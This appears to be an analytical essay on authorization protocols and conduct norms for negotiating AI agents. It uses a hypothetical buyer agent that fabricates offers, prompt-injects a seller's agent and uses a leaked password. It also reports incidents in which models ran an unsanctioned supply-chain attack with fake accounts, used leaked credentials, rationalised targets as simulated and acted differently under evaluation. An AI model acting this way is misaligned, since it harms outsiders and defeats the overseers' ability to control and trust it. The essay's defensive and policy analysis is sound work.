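The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes a common language for agents that are "potentially opaque" to each other. The agents can exchange messages and files and work on shared tasks without needing access to each other's internals. A's agent therefore doesn't need to see the instructions given to B's agent, but the protocol cannot stop it from asking for them.

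Before it sends a message, A's agent fetches B's agent card, a short file that B publishes about its agent. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* requires the card to include a name, a description, a version number, the agent's capabilities and the interfaces others can use to reach it. The card must also list the agent's skills, each with an identifier, a name, a description and tags. B's card might list a single skill called "price quote", described as "gives a price for a product and quantity". A's agent then picks the first interface on the card that it supports.

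The listed skill is good evidence that B invites questions about price, which helps A justify its first request. But a list of skills is closer to an advertisement than a licence, and the card has no standard field for what callers may not do. B could add "no more than 50 quotes a day" to the description, and a language model would probably interpret it correctly. However, A's agent has reason to be careful with such text, because a stranger wrote the card and it could contain a prompt injection.

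A card can also name security schemes, the ways a caller may prove its identity, such as a key or a login. The schemes, the card's digital signature and the name of the company providing the agent are all optional (specification.website). An article published by the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, calls an unsigned card "a suggestion", since an impostor may have published it. If one did, any permission on the card did not come from B.

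### Getting a token for a price request

MCP was designed to connect agents to tools, but B could offer its sales agent as one of those tools. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out how A's agent would then get permission. It uses OAuth, a standard that gives a program limited access to an account without giving it the account's password. For the first step of the purchase, the exchange would go roughly like this:

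1. A's agent asks B's server for a price.
2. The server refuses with the code 401. Its reply names the permission needed, say "quotes:read", and tells the agent where to find B's authorization server, which issues permissions.
3. The agent contacts the authorization server and identifies itself, for example with the address of a file that describes it.
4. The agent opens a browser window in which A's employee logs in and approves the request.
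5. The authorization server returns a temporary code, which the agent exchanges for an access token.
6. The agent repeats its question with the token attached. B's server checks that the token is valid, has not expired and was issued for that server, then lets the sales agent answer.

MCP does not fix the format of the token. Many systems use a signed list of fields, which for this request might look as follows, with plain words in place of web addresses and computer time:

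```
{
  "iss": "Company B login service",
  "aud": "Company B sales server",
  "sub": "Company A purchasing account",
  "client_id": "Company A buying agent",
  "scope": "quotes:read",
  "exp": "15:00 today"
}
```

The first two fields identify who issued the token and which server should accept it. The next two identify the account and the software acting for it. The last two contain the scope and the expiry time.

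If A's agent later tries to place an order with this token, B's server should return a 403 "insufficient scope" error that lists the missing permission. An agent working for a user should normally respond by requesting that permission, which gives the user and B's authorization server a chance to decline. This error is a far clearer barrier than a chatbot's refusal. A court applying *Van Buren* could easily find that the gate was closed, and A's agent would have no excuse for looking for another way in.

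The arrangement has two weaknesses. Authorization is optional in MCP, so B may leave its server open to everyone, as companies often do with a public chat window. The tokens are also bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. If B's sales agent leaked a token for the customer database instead of a password, A's agent could use it there, and the database would treat the request as authorized. MCP forbids servers to accept tokens issued for other servers, which limits where a stolen token works but not who can use it.

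### Proving who sent the agent

The login in step 4 works when A has an account with B. For cases where A has no account, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on signed web requests, usually called Web Bot Auth. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the method. The company that provides the agent keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key at a web address. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the address, and B's server fetches the public key from there to check the signature. The document is a working group draft dated 1 September 2026, not yet a standard.

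Signatures would remove one excuse for unlabelled agents, because an agent can present itself as Chrome so that pages display properly and still identify itself through its signature. Perplexity would still have a reason to leave its agent unlabelled, since Amazon could block a labelled one.

A valid signature proves only that somebody with a key published at that address signed the request. According to the draft, B cannot tell from the signature which company runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone has permitted the request. If A rents its buying agent from a software company, the signature may identify that company and not A. An agent can also abandon one address and start again at another. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest agents that want websites to recognize them.

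Someone has to vouch for the link between an agent and the person or organization it acts for. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues propose three linked tokens, built on OAuth and a related login standard, that identify the user, describe the agent, and record which powers the user has delegated to it. B could then check that an employee of A had sent the buying agent. South and colleagues also propose translating plain-language instructions into precise access rules that people can inspect. This works well for "use only the purchasing account", but it is less clear what rule "get the best price" would produce, because that instruction does not mention what the agent may do to the seller.

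Payments need stronger proof of what the user agreed to, and Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to provide it. As first published, AP2 relies on signed documents called mandates. If the employee will not be present for the purchase, an intent mandate sets limits in advance, such as 500 boxes of paper for no more than $4,000. An employee who is present approves a cart mandate with the exact goods and price, which the seller has also signed. A separate payment mandate shows banks and card networks that an agent took part.

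Mandates protect A from an agent that overspends and help B show that A agreed to pay, but they could hurt B in the one-dollar sale. If A's agent tricked B's agent into accepting that price, B's software might sign the cart, and A would have a valid signature on a price that nobody at B wanted. B could still argue mistake, as in any other contract, but it would have to explain why the signature shouldn't bind it.

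In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun to examine how such standards apply to agents. In February 2026, it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, inviting comments until 2 April. The paper proposed a project to demonstrate existing standards, including OAuth, with AI agents. NIST asked how organizations should identify agents, restrict their access, trace their actions back to a person and limit the harm from prompt injection. The paper created no rules, and its suggested uses were inside a single enterprise, where one organization can issue every identity and monitor every agent. A and B have no common administrator, so the project could succeed without solving much of their problem.

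### What a valid token cannot prevent

Suppose A's agent holds the token shown above. All 2,000 of its queries ask for a quote, so they all fall within "quotes:read". The token would look the same whether A were comparing suppliers or trying to work out the lowest price B would accept, because a scope describes an action, usually without the reason for it.

The token check also doesn't stop the invented offer from a rival or the manipulative text. B's server checks the token before the sales agent reads the message, and this check doesn't cover whether the message is true or contains an injected instruction. Steps 2 to 4 of the purchase can therefore take place in one properly authorized session. Only the last step, opening the customer database, needs a permission that A's agent never received.

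The importance of the missing purpose depends on the law. Under *Van Buren*, people do not exceed the access they already have by misusing it, so a token limited to "buying only" might add little to a CFAA claim. The limit could matter more in England, where the court in *Lennon* considered the purpose of the sender's messages. It could also matter more in a contract dispute, where B could point to a limit that A had accepted.

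The token does let B count the queries from each account and refuse the fifty-first in a day with the code 429, which means "too many requests". If A's agent then registers under another name and continues, B has evidence of evasion and no longer has to argue about how many queries are too many.

### Fields for rate and testing

Rate is the easiest of these limits to express. The IETF is drafting standard RateLimit headers that let a server specify how many requests it allows in a given period. B could use them to announce a limit of 50 quotes a day.

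An agent can also announce its own intentions. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), written by employees of Cloudflare and Amazon, proposes a card on which the calling agent's provider can state its purpose, the content it seeks and the rate of requests to expect. The examples of content include "Vulnerability scanning", so a tester could openly identify itself as one. But "purpose" means what the provider will do with the data it collects, and the example rate is an average of ten requests a second. At that rate, A's agent could send all 2,000 queries in less than four minutes without exceeding the rate on its card.

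Everything on this card is the caller's claim, and the draft forbids websites from treating it as verified. The card also doesn't show that B gave permission. If A declared a vulnerability scan and B's server replied as usual, A might argue that B had agreed, but B's software may have ignored a field it did not understand, as the draft specifies.

Security teams have an older file called security.txt, standardized in 2022, which gives researchers a contact and can link to a disclosure policy. Under the standard, readers should not treat the file's presence or absence as granting or denying permission to test, but an organization could state such permission in the linked policy or in a new field.

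| Document | Who makes the statement | Rate | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A agent card | B | No standard field | No standard field |
| MCP access token | B's authorization server | No standard field | Only if B invents a scope for it |
| RateLimit headers (draft) | B | Number of requests and period | No |
| Caller's card (Guerreiro and colleagues, draft) | A's provider | Expected rate | Free text, with no reply from B |
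| security.txt | B | No | Link to a policy |

None of these has a standard field for the target to consent to adversarial queries, such as attempts to make its agent reveal its instructions. HackerOne's machine-readable lists of the systems a programme covers come closest, but the conditions for testing are mostly written in prose.

Adding a field to security.txt would be the easiest fix. An agent could check it before its first request, and a small company could fill it in within minutes. But the field would give everyone the same permission, including people B would never choose to let in. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, by Samuele Marro, Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes a more detailed file in which a website lists the interactions it allows agents to have. It resembles robots.txt and, like it, depends on agents choosing to obey.

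B could instead issue a testing token to each approved researcher. Rich Authorization Requests, a 2023 extension of OAuth, lets a token carry structured details rather than just a short label. For example, B could authorize prompt injection against its sales agent only, up to 500 messages a day, until the end of the month. B would know whose tests it was seeing and could withdraw permission if something went wrong. However, MCP does not list this extension among the OAuth standards it builds on, and companies would have to agree on a vocabulary before an agent could read every target's conditions. A token also cannot enforce a condition such as "stop when you see personal data", because that depends on the tester's agent recognizing the data.

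Blycha and colleagues propose a much broader scheme. They would register AI systems as legal objects, each tied to an identified person or company, and attach machine-readable legal terms that software checks whenever the agent acts. They also want organizations to admit only registered agents. Permission to test could be one of those terms, and revoking an agent's authority would take effect wherever software checked the registry. But the scheme needs legislation, registries and wide adoption before it helps B much, and someone would still have to write terms that distinguish a tough negotiator from an attacker. For testing alone, B could get most of the benefit far more simply by publishing a field that tells researchers where to apply and giving a token to those it accepts.

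### What a court could learn from the records

If A and B end up in court, the login and refusal records may be the most useful. B's authorization server would have a record that an account belonging to A approved the agent at a certain time, for price quotes only. Any later 403 or 429 reply would show that B had communicated a limit to A's agent. As with terms of service, it is still an open question whether that counts as notice to a person at A.

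The same records could help A's employee. Approving "quotes:read" is evidence that the employee wanted quotes, not that they intended to open a customer database. A prosecutor looking for evidence of intent would learn more from A's own logs, which might include the agent's reasoning and show whether a manager had read it.

B wrote its own logs and issued the token that appears in them, so A could claim that B had altered the entries. A signature made with A's private key is better evidence, because B never holds that key and so cannot produce the signature. Meunier and Major forbid signing with shared secrets partly for this reason.

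However, a signed request may not prove to B what A's agent said. By default, the signature covers the name of the website and the address of the signer's keys, but not the body of the message, which contains the false offer and the manipulative text. Anyone who captured one of A's signed requests could also attach its signature to a different message to B until the signature expired, which the draft recommends should be within 24 hours. To tie A to the words, A's agent would have to include and sign a digest, a short code calculated from the text. The draft allows this but doesn't require it, because most automated requests have no body and the extra step would slow down those that do. For agents that negotiate, the digest seems well worth the delay.

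The U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence already cover such material. B must offer enough evidence for a jury to find that a record is what B says it is, and a qualified person can certify that an electronic system produces accurate results. These rules address whether the record is genuine, but the court would still have to decide whether A is responsible for its agent and what B had permitted.

The evidence may also be scattered. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) points out that an MCP connection can involve a user, a host application, and several clients and servers, across more than one organization. A separate company may run the authorization server. B might need records from all of them, and some will have deleted theirs by the time B asks.

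### If every agent has to identify itself

Websites could refuse any agent that does not identify itself. Nottingham (2026), in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, a draft written to inform the IETF's discussions, records the fear that new bots would then struggle to get started and markets would become more concentrated. A large company can register with every important website and negotiate when one blocks it, but a two-person start-up, a researcher or somebody running an agent at home may get no reply from those websites.

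But signatures could also help small operators. Websites now block many bots by internet address, which often hurts those that rent servers and share addresses with strangers. These operators also lose any reputation they have when they change hosting companies. A signature would let them keep it.

Identification also affects bargaining. Nottingham notes that some websites already try to keep commercially sensitive information, such as prices, away from bots. If B can recognize A's agent on every visit, it can remember what A paid last time and quote accordingly. B has much less information for tailoring its price when a buyer asks anonymously, or when a journalist or an auditor does so to check whether B charges everyone the same.

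The privacy problem is most serious for individuals. Meunier and Major advise against keys tied to a particular person, because websites could use them to track that person. The delegation tokens that South and colleagues propose can identify the user to the website, which is information a court would want when looking for someone responsible. It is difficult to protect users from tracking and also make them identifiable to a court, at least by default.

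Anonymous credentials offer a partial solution. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system in which an agent first registers with an organization called an anchor, which checks it against a published policy. The policy might require proof that the operator is a registered company, or a payment of $100. The agent then proves to B that it was approved by an anchor that B trusts, without revealing which of the anchor's customers it is. B gives the agent a credential that works for a limited number of requests.

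With a limit of 50 quotes, this would prevent the 2,000 queries unless A registered 40 times, which would be expensive with a $100 registration fee. It would do little to stop a single manipulative message. B could not look up who sent it, ban that agent or connect the visit with an earlier one. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that some patterns of misuse would become harder to detect. The draft is at an early stage and has not had significant security analysis.

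B can set different rules for different requests. It could let anyone ask for a few prices, accept an anonymous credential from buyers who want more, and require a named account to place an order. B should require anyone who wants permission to attack its sales agent to identify themselves, so that it can distinguish them from an intruder and reach them if a test goes wrong. Unsigned requests should not count against a buyer who only wants a price. As Meunier and Major point out, a website learns nothing about the sender from an unsigned request, not even whether the sender is a machine.

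## Which norms should agents be trained to respect?

Even if company B publishes its limits and checks every access token, company A's agent can still invent a rival's offer or try to take over B's agent. B therefore also depends on how A's agent tends to behave, which the agent's developer shapes through training and its operator shapes through instructions.

### Where the norms come from

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue that agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should refuse to break a broad set of laws, including core criminal law, even if the person in charge orders it. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents loyal only to whoever runs them. A human henchman may refuse an illegal order out of conscience or fear of prison, but an AI agent can't be imprisoned. O'Keefe and colleagues point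 out that language models can already read laws and reason about them, so programmers don't have to translate each law into code, as older proposals assumed.

For A's agent, this approach rules out the last step of the purchase, since a human clerk who opened a supplier's database with a leaked password would be breaking the law. It gives less guidance on the other steps. American courts have not decided whether extracting a chatbot's instructions is hacking, so an agent told to follow the law would have to guess. Following the law also permits most hard bargaining, including some that is unpleasant.

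Developers' own rules cover more of these norms. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. It should almost never lie to anyone, and should stay within the scope of its permissions. If another agent relays an approval that it had no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody approved, which it may need to check. During the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent instead accepted a fellow agent's "GO" as authorization.

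OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. At the end of 2025, it required models to avoid illegal actions, keep to a scope agreed with the user, and give no authority by default to instructions in web pages or tool results. Its honesty rules focused on the user, and it gave less guidance on a model's duties to a stranger on the other side of a deal.

Professional security testers have the most practical customs. Before a test, the client and the tester agree on rules of engagement, which typically list the systems, the permitted techniques and an emergency contact. Happe and colleagues trace these customs to long debates about consent, harm and disclosure. They also apply the older engineering principle of fail-safe defaults to agents, which should be unable to copy data out or run a malicious operation unless a human overseer has explicitly authorized it. But these customs developed for people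 who know they are attacking something, and a purchasing agent may end up carrying out an attack when nobody has planned a test.

### Eight candidate norms

The table applies eight norms drawn from these sources to company A's purchase. All of them allow the opening request for a price.

| Norm | Effect on A's later steps |
|---|---|
| Say that you are an AI and for whom you act | Rules out none of them, but the agent must identify itself |
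| Use the channel offered | Rules out opening the database |
| Stop when refused | Rules out whatever B has told A to stop doing |
| Limit volume | Rules out most of the 2,000 queries |
| Do not disguise instructions as data | Rules out manipulative text that poses as something else |
| Never use credentials you come across | Rules out opening the database |
| Get a human's approval before any security test | Rules out the manipulative text and the break-in unless B agreed to a test |
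| Stop and report when access exceeds scope | Requires the agent to leave the database and tell someone |

**Identification.** An agent that identifies itself lets B apply the right rules and complain to the right company. A loses little when its agent says it is an AI, unless B turns software away, but A can lose money if the agent names it. Human buyers have often used intermediaries for this reason. In the 1960s, Disney bought land for its Florida park through companies with other names, because sellers would have raised their prices if they had known who was buying. It seems reasonable to require an agent to admit that it is an AI whenever someone asks, and to name its operator before it places an order or runs a test, but not before it asks about a price, since an anonymous question does B no obvious harm.

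**Agents should use the channels an organization offers, and only for their intended purpose.** B's sales chat, for example, is for talking about sales. The norm has to cover purpose because the OpenAI agents that filled a German programming wiki with messages to each other were using an edit button that the site offered to everyone. Some tasks will fail because the proper channel is slow or broken, but a failed purchase usually does less harm than an intrusion.

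A refusal is the clearest evidence an agent will get that it lacks permission. Anthropic recounts that an autonomous agent called MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library, to pressure him into accepting code he had rejected. If B turns down $900, A's agent may still offer $950, because bargaining would be impossible if buyers had to leave at the first "no". But if B tells it to stop asking, it should stop, and should not come back under another name. An agent that suspects a refusal is a technical error can ask a person at B.

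It is hard to set a fixed limit on how many quotes an agent may request. A buyer comparing 50 products in three quantities with two delivery dates has an honest reason to request 300 quotes, while someone trying to find B's lowest price for one product may need far fewer. If B has published a limit, the agent should obey it. Otherwise, a better rule is to request only quotes that A might act on. That rule excludes most of A's 2,000 queries, which repeat the same request with new wording and pretexts. Following it costs A real money, because this kind of probing is an effective way to find B's lowest price.

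**Disguised instructions.** Hiding an order in material that another agent is asked to work on exploits a weakness that agent can't fix. The norm against this is slightly too narrow as worded, because it doesn't cover a message that openly tells B's agent to ignore its operator. The attack on the ambient-code reviewer had both a disguised version and an open one. A wider rule would forbid any text meant to make another agent abandon its operator's instructions. An agent could test a draft message by asking whether it would still work if B's sales manager read it. An argument about order size would still work, but an injected command would not. This rule is one of the easiest to defend because honest buyers would lose almost nothing by following it.

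**Credentials.** Finding a password does not give anyone permission to use it, and a simple filter can enforce this rule. The rule needs a qualification because employees leave keys in shared folders and then ask an agent to repair the program that uses them. The agent should ask before using such a key, which takes a minute. OpenAI's agents used leaked credentials at Hugging Face and several other services, so this norm would have prevented much of what happened in 2026.

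Before an agent from organization A tests a system at organization B, two people have to agree: one at A who wants the test and one at B who can permit it. A manager at A cannot consent for B, however senior, and neither can another agent. A published disclosure policy can serve as B's consent if it covers the system. Getting approval slows defenders down, sometimes at night or on a weekend when an attacker would not wait, but that delay seems acceptable when the system belongs to someone else.

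**Stopping and reporting.** Even a careful agent will sometimes reach a system it should not, as Irregular's model did when an invented name matched a real website. Leaving at once limits the harm, and a report lets the owner change the password. Operators may dislike this norm because the report is also evidence against them. If agents report directly to outsiders, an attacker could provoke a false alarm to learn what the agent knows. The agent could instead report to its operator, which would then have to tell the owner promptly. This works only if somebody acts on the report. OpenAI's staff had an alert about an ExploitGym run two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and let the run continue.

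### Bluffing

None of the eight norms rules out A's invented offer from a rival supplier. People disagree far more about bluffing than about stealing passwords. In a 1968 *Harvard Business Review* article, Albert Carr compared business to poker, where a bluff wrongs nobody because all the players know the rules. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer may not lie to the other side about a material fact, but a statement about what price a client would accept does not ordinarily count as one.

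On that view, an agent with a limit of $1,000 could say "I can't go above $900", but could not say "another supplier has offered me $900". Anthropic's constitution is stricter and rules out both statements, because both are lies. Sellers expect the first, but the agent could get most of the same benefit by offering $900 and declining to discuss its limit. Declining is honest, and B has no right to know what A would pay.

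Carr's comparison also depends on everyone having agreed to play. B's agent may belong to a small shop whose owner set it up in an afternoon and never considered whether customers would lie to it. Developers have another reason for caution, because a model that learns to deceive strangers for its user's benefit might also deceive the user in its reports.

Honesty could even benefit A. If sellers knew that a certain model never invented offers, they would take it seriously when it cited a real one. But they would have to know which model they were dealing with, and the model would have to follow the rule. Claude Opus 5 made up competitors' quotes in the Vending-Bench simulation after Anthropic had published its rule against such lies.

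Agents should therefore be barred from inventing offers, as lawyers already are. Whether an agent may misstate its own limit is harder to decide, and an operator could reasonably be allowed to choose, provided its agent does not go on to deceive people who don't know they are in a negotiation.

### The UK AI Security Institute's July incident

The best evidence on whether agents follow such norms comes from an accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates advanced models, was testing models' hacking ability. It gave each model a simulated network and asked it to retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately makes such tests permissive by allowing internet access and turning off some safety filters. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*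 (2026) adds that nobody had told the models to stay off the internet.

eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that AI agents took 19 unauthorized actions across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

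The worst run involved a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people will install. Mythos 5 searched GitHub for projects that matched the theme of its exercise and chose one that nobody had approved as a target, maintained by a real person with no connection to the exercise. It proposed a malicious change, lied about its identity by creating several fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept, and hid a prompt injection for AI coding assistants. The maintainer refused the change, and the institute found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

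Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas" throughout. This could have been an honest mistake, since most of the model's environment was simulated. If so, telling the model that the maintainer was real should have stopped it.

### Telling the model that the target is real

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident offline. Long tasks outgrow a model's working memory, so software periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious change, replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real. The model resumed work from the edited summary, while a simulator produced realistic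 responses to its commands.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. Yet when the researchers stopped and asked it, about four additions on average were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. The model could apply the norm when asked but didn't do so while working.

The researchers then added a section to the summary that told the model, in capital letters, not to attack. It still attacked in three of 25 runs, which is alarming, but the explicit order had much more effect than 16 facts from which the model could have worked out the same thing. With only 25 runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. An order from the operator at the start of the task might work better than one in a summary.

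The model had poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude. Mythos 5 took the file as bait planted by the exercise's designers, though many human programmers keep one. Another reason was that a proper exercise would never authorize an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer could not be a stranger. The model thus used the norm against attacking strangers as an excuse for breaking it. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, because the bad arguments all favored continuing. They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task, but they did not have enough information about Anthropic's training to confirm this.

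Anthropic's constitution warns Claude about almost exactly this, asking it to avoid motivated reasoning when it meets an obstacle and to be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal. Mythos 5 fell short of these instructions, and in the replays five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently continued the attack in circumstances where, when asked, they stated that it would cause real harm. This gap between what the models stated and what they did depended partly on the question. When they were asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap, all of them Anthropic's.

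### Newer models

The replays cover only one incident, so the institute also built 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target and a tempting target outside the permitted scope. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to the out-of-scope target, as a share of runs, and the main reason in its written reasoning for not doing so in the other runs.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
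|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A model's reasons for not attacking matter as much as how often it attacks. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but mostly because it expected one to fail, so a more capable model may not hold back. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in pre-release tests, the OpenAI model made more unsanctioned attacks than either of its predecessors. Opus 4.8's rate of 8% may be too low, because the model ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200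 runs.

Anthropic's newer models appear to behave much better, and Opus 5.5 also left the maintainer alone in the replays. But the newer models are also better at noticing tests. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as intended) in only 2% of runs, and its successors did so much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents a disagreement over whether improved training or awareness of testing explains the better behavior, but the institute says only that it cannot tell how much each contributed.

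Awareness can also distort results in the other direction. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the responses to its commands were fabricated, so it might have been more careful with a real maintainer. But it still broke the rules of the exercise, and in July Mythos 5 had been just as confident but wrong.

In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, but this norm seems hard to instil. The company's researchers looked inside Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs that it was treating a situation as a test and letting that affect a real choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that they found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic has not estimated how much, or in which direction, this changes the model's behaviour.

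Like the figures from the Hugging Face incident, these rates are weak evidence of how often A's buying agent would misbehave. They are more useful for choosing how to word a norm. "Do not harm real outsiders" requires the model to decide who is real, and Mythos 5 got that wrong whenever the wrong answer was convenient. "Do not use a password that nobody gave you" applies whether or not the model is in a simulation, and the operator's software can check it. Software checks matter because a model's explanations can mislead a monitor as well as the model itself. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic found its monitoring would probably have missed one of its earlier incidents, because the model's reasoning made the attack look legitimate. That was one of four cases in which Claude had been told it had no internet access. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts afterwards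 and found no others as serious.

### If disclosure invites discrimination

An agent that identifies itself as an AI may get a worse price or no answer, and Amazon has shown that this worry is realistic. But Wu points out that other companies are starting to give agents access on negotiated terms. Shopify now lets agents find products and check out through its own system, and OpenAI and the payments company Stripe have built a standard for selling through agents.

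Some companies will still refuse to deal with agents that admit to being software. The alternative is to train agents to deny it, but a developer would probably struggle to confine that lie to websites that discriminate. If agents had to answer truthfully when asked, but didn't have to volunteer their operator's name to get a price, B would have less information on which to discriminate.

### If caution blocks useful audits

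Rules against hacking tools have hindered defenders before. In 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms exports, added intrusion software to their controls. Happe and colleagues recount that this disrupted ordinary work, such as sharing vulnerabilities across borders and running international bug bounties. After researchers and companies protested, the United States declined to implement the rule as written, and the members narrowed it.

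Developers face a similar choice today. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 acknowledges that Fable's safeguards will keep blocking some harmless security work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in tests without the usual extra safeguards, the model helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model compared, but also refused malicious requests least often. Reducing refusals of harmless and dual-use requests apparently tends to reduce refusals of malicious ones too.

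A norm based on permission avoids some of this conflict, because it lets an agent use dangerous techniques on a system whose owner has agreed. The agent then has to verify that the owner agreed, since an attacker can also claim to have permission. Anthropic partly handles this by vetting the people and organizations that can use Mythos 5.1 directly.

Some auditors cannot get permission because the target would refuse, such as a researcher checking whether B's agent quotes higher prices to women. This audit needs false customer profiles but no passwords, injected commands or heavy traffic. An exception to the identification norm would therefore be enough, provided a named human researcher decides on the deception and is accountable for it. The exception should not cover an agent that decides for itself that its deception counts as research, since Mythos 5 readily produced reasons why its targets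 were acceptable.

### If ruthless agents win

A company that trains its agent to respect norms may lose business to one that does not. In Microsoft's simulated market, prompt injection diverted every payment from some buyers' agents to dishonest sellers, leaving honest sellers with nothing from those buyers. No developer can remove this competitive pressure alone. O'Keefe and colleagues' approach helps here because a law that binds all agents does not put the honest ones at a disadvantage.

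But the objection applies unevenly to the five steps, and A gives up very little by following norms against some of them. If A's agent tricks B's into a sale for one dollar, B can refuse to ship, and a court would probably let it. If A's agent opens the database, A risks a lawsuit for records it may have no use for. Even OpenAI's agents gained nothing on their test by attacking Hugging Face.

The 2,000 queries are different, because A can keep what it learns about B's lowest price and nobody may ever object. A considerate buyer does pay more in this case. If B can't tell considerate buyers from rivals that probe, and raises its opening price for everyone, the considerate buyer may pay for its rivals' probing too. B can do more to prevent this than A's developer can, because B can keep its lowest price out of its agent's instructions. The sales agent could then send each offer to a separate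 program that answers yes or no and limits how often anyone may ask.
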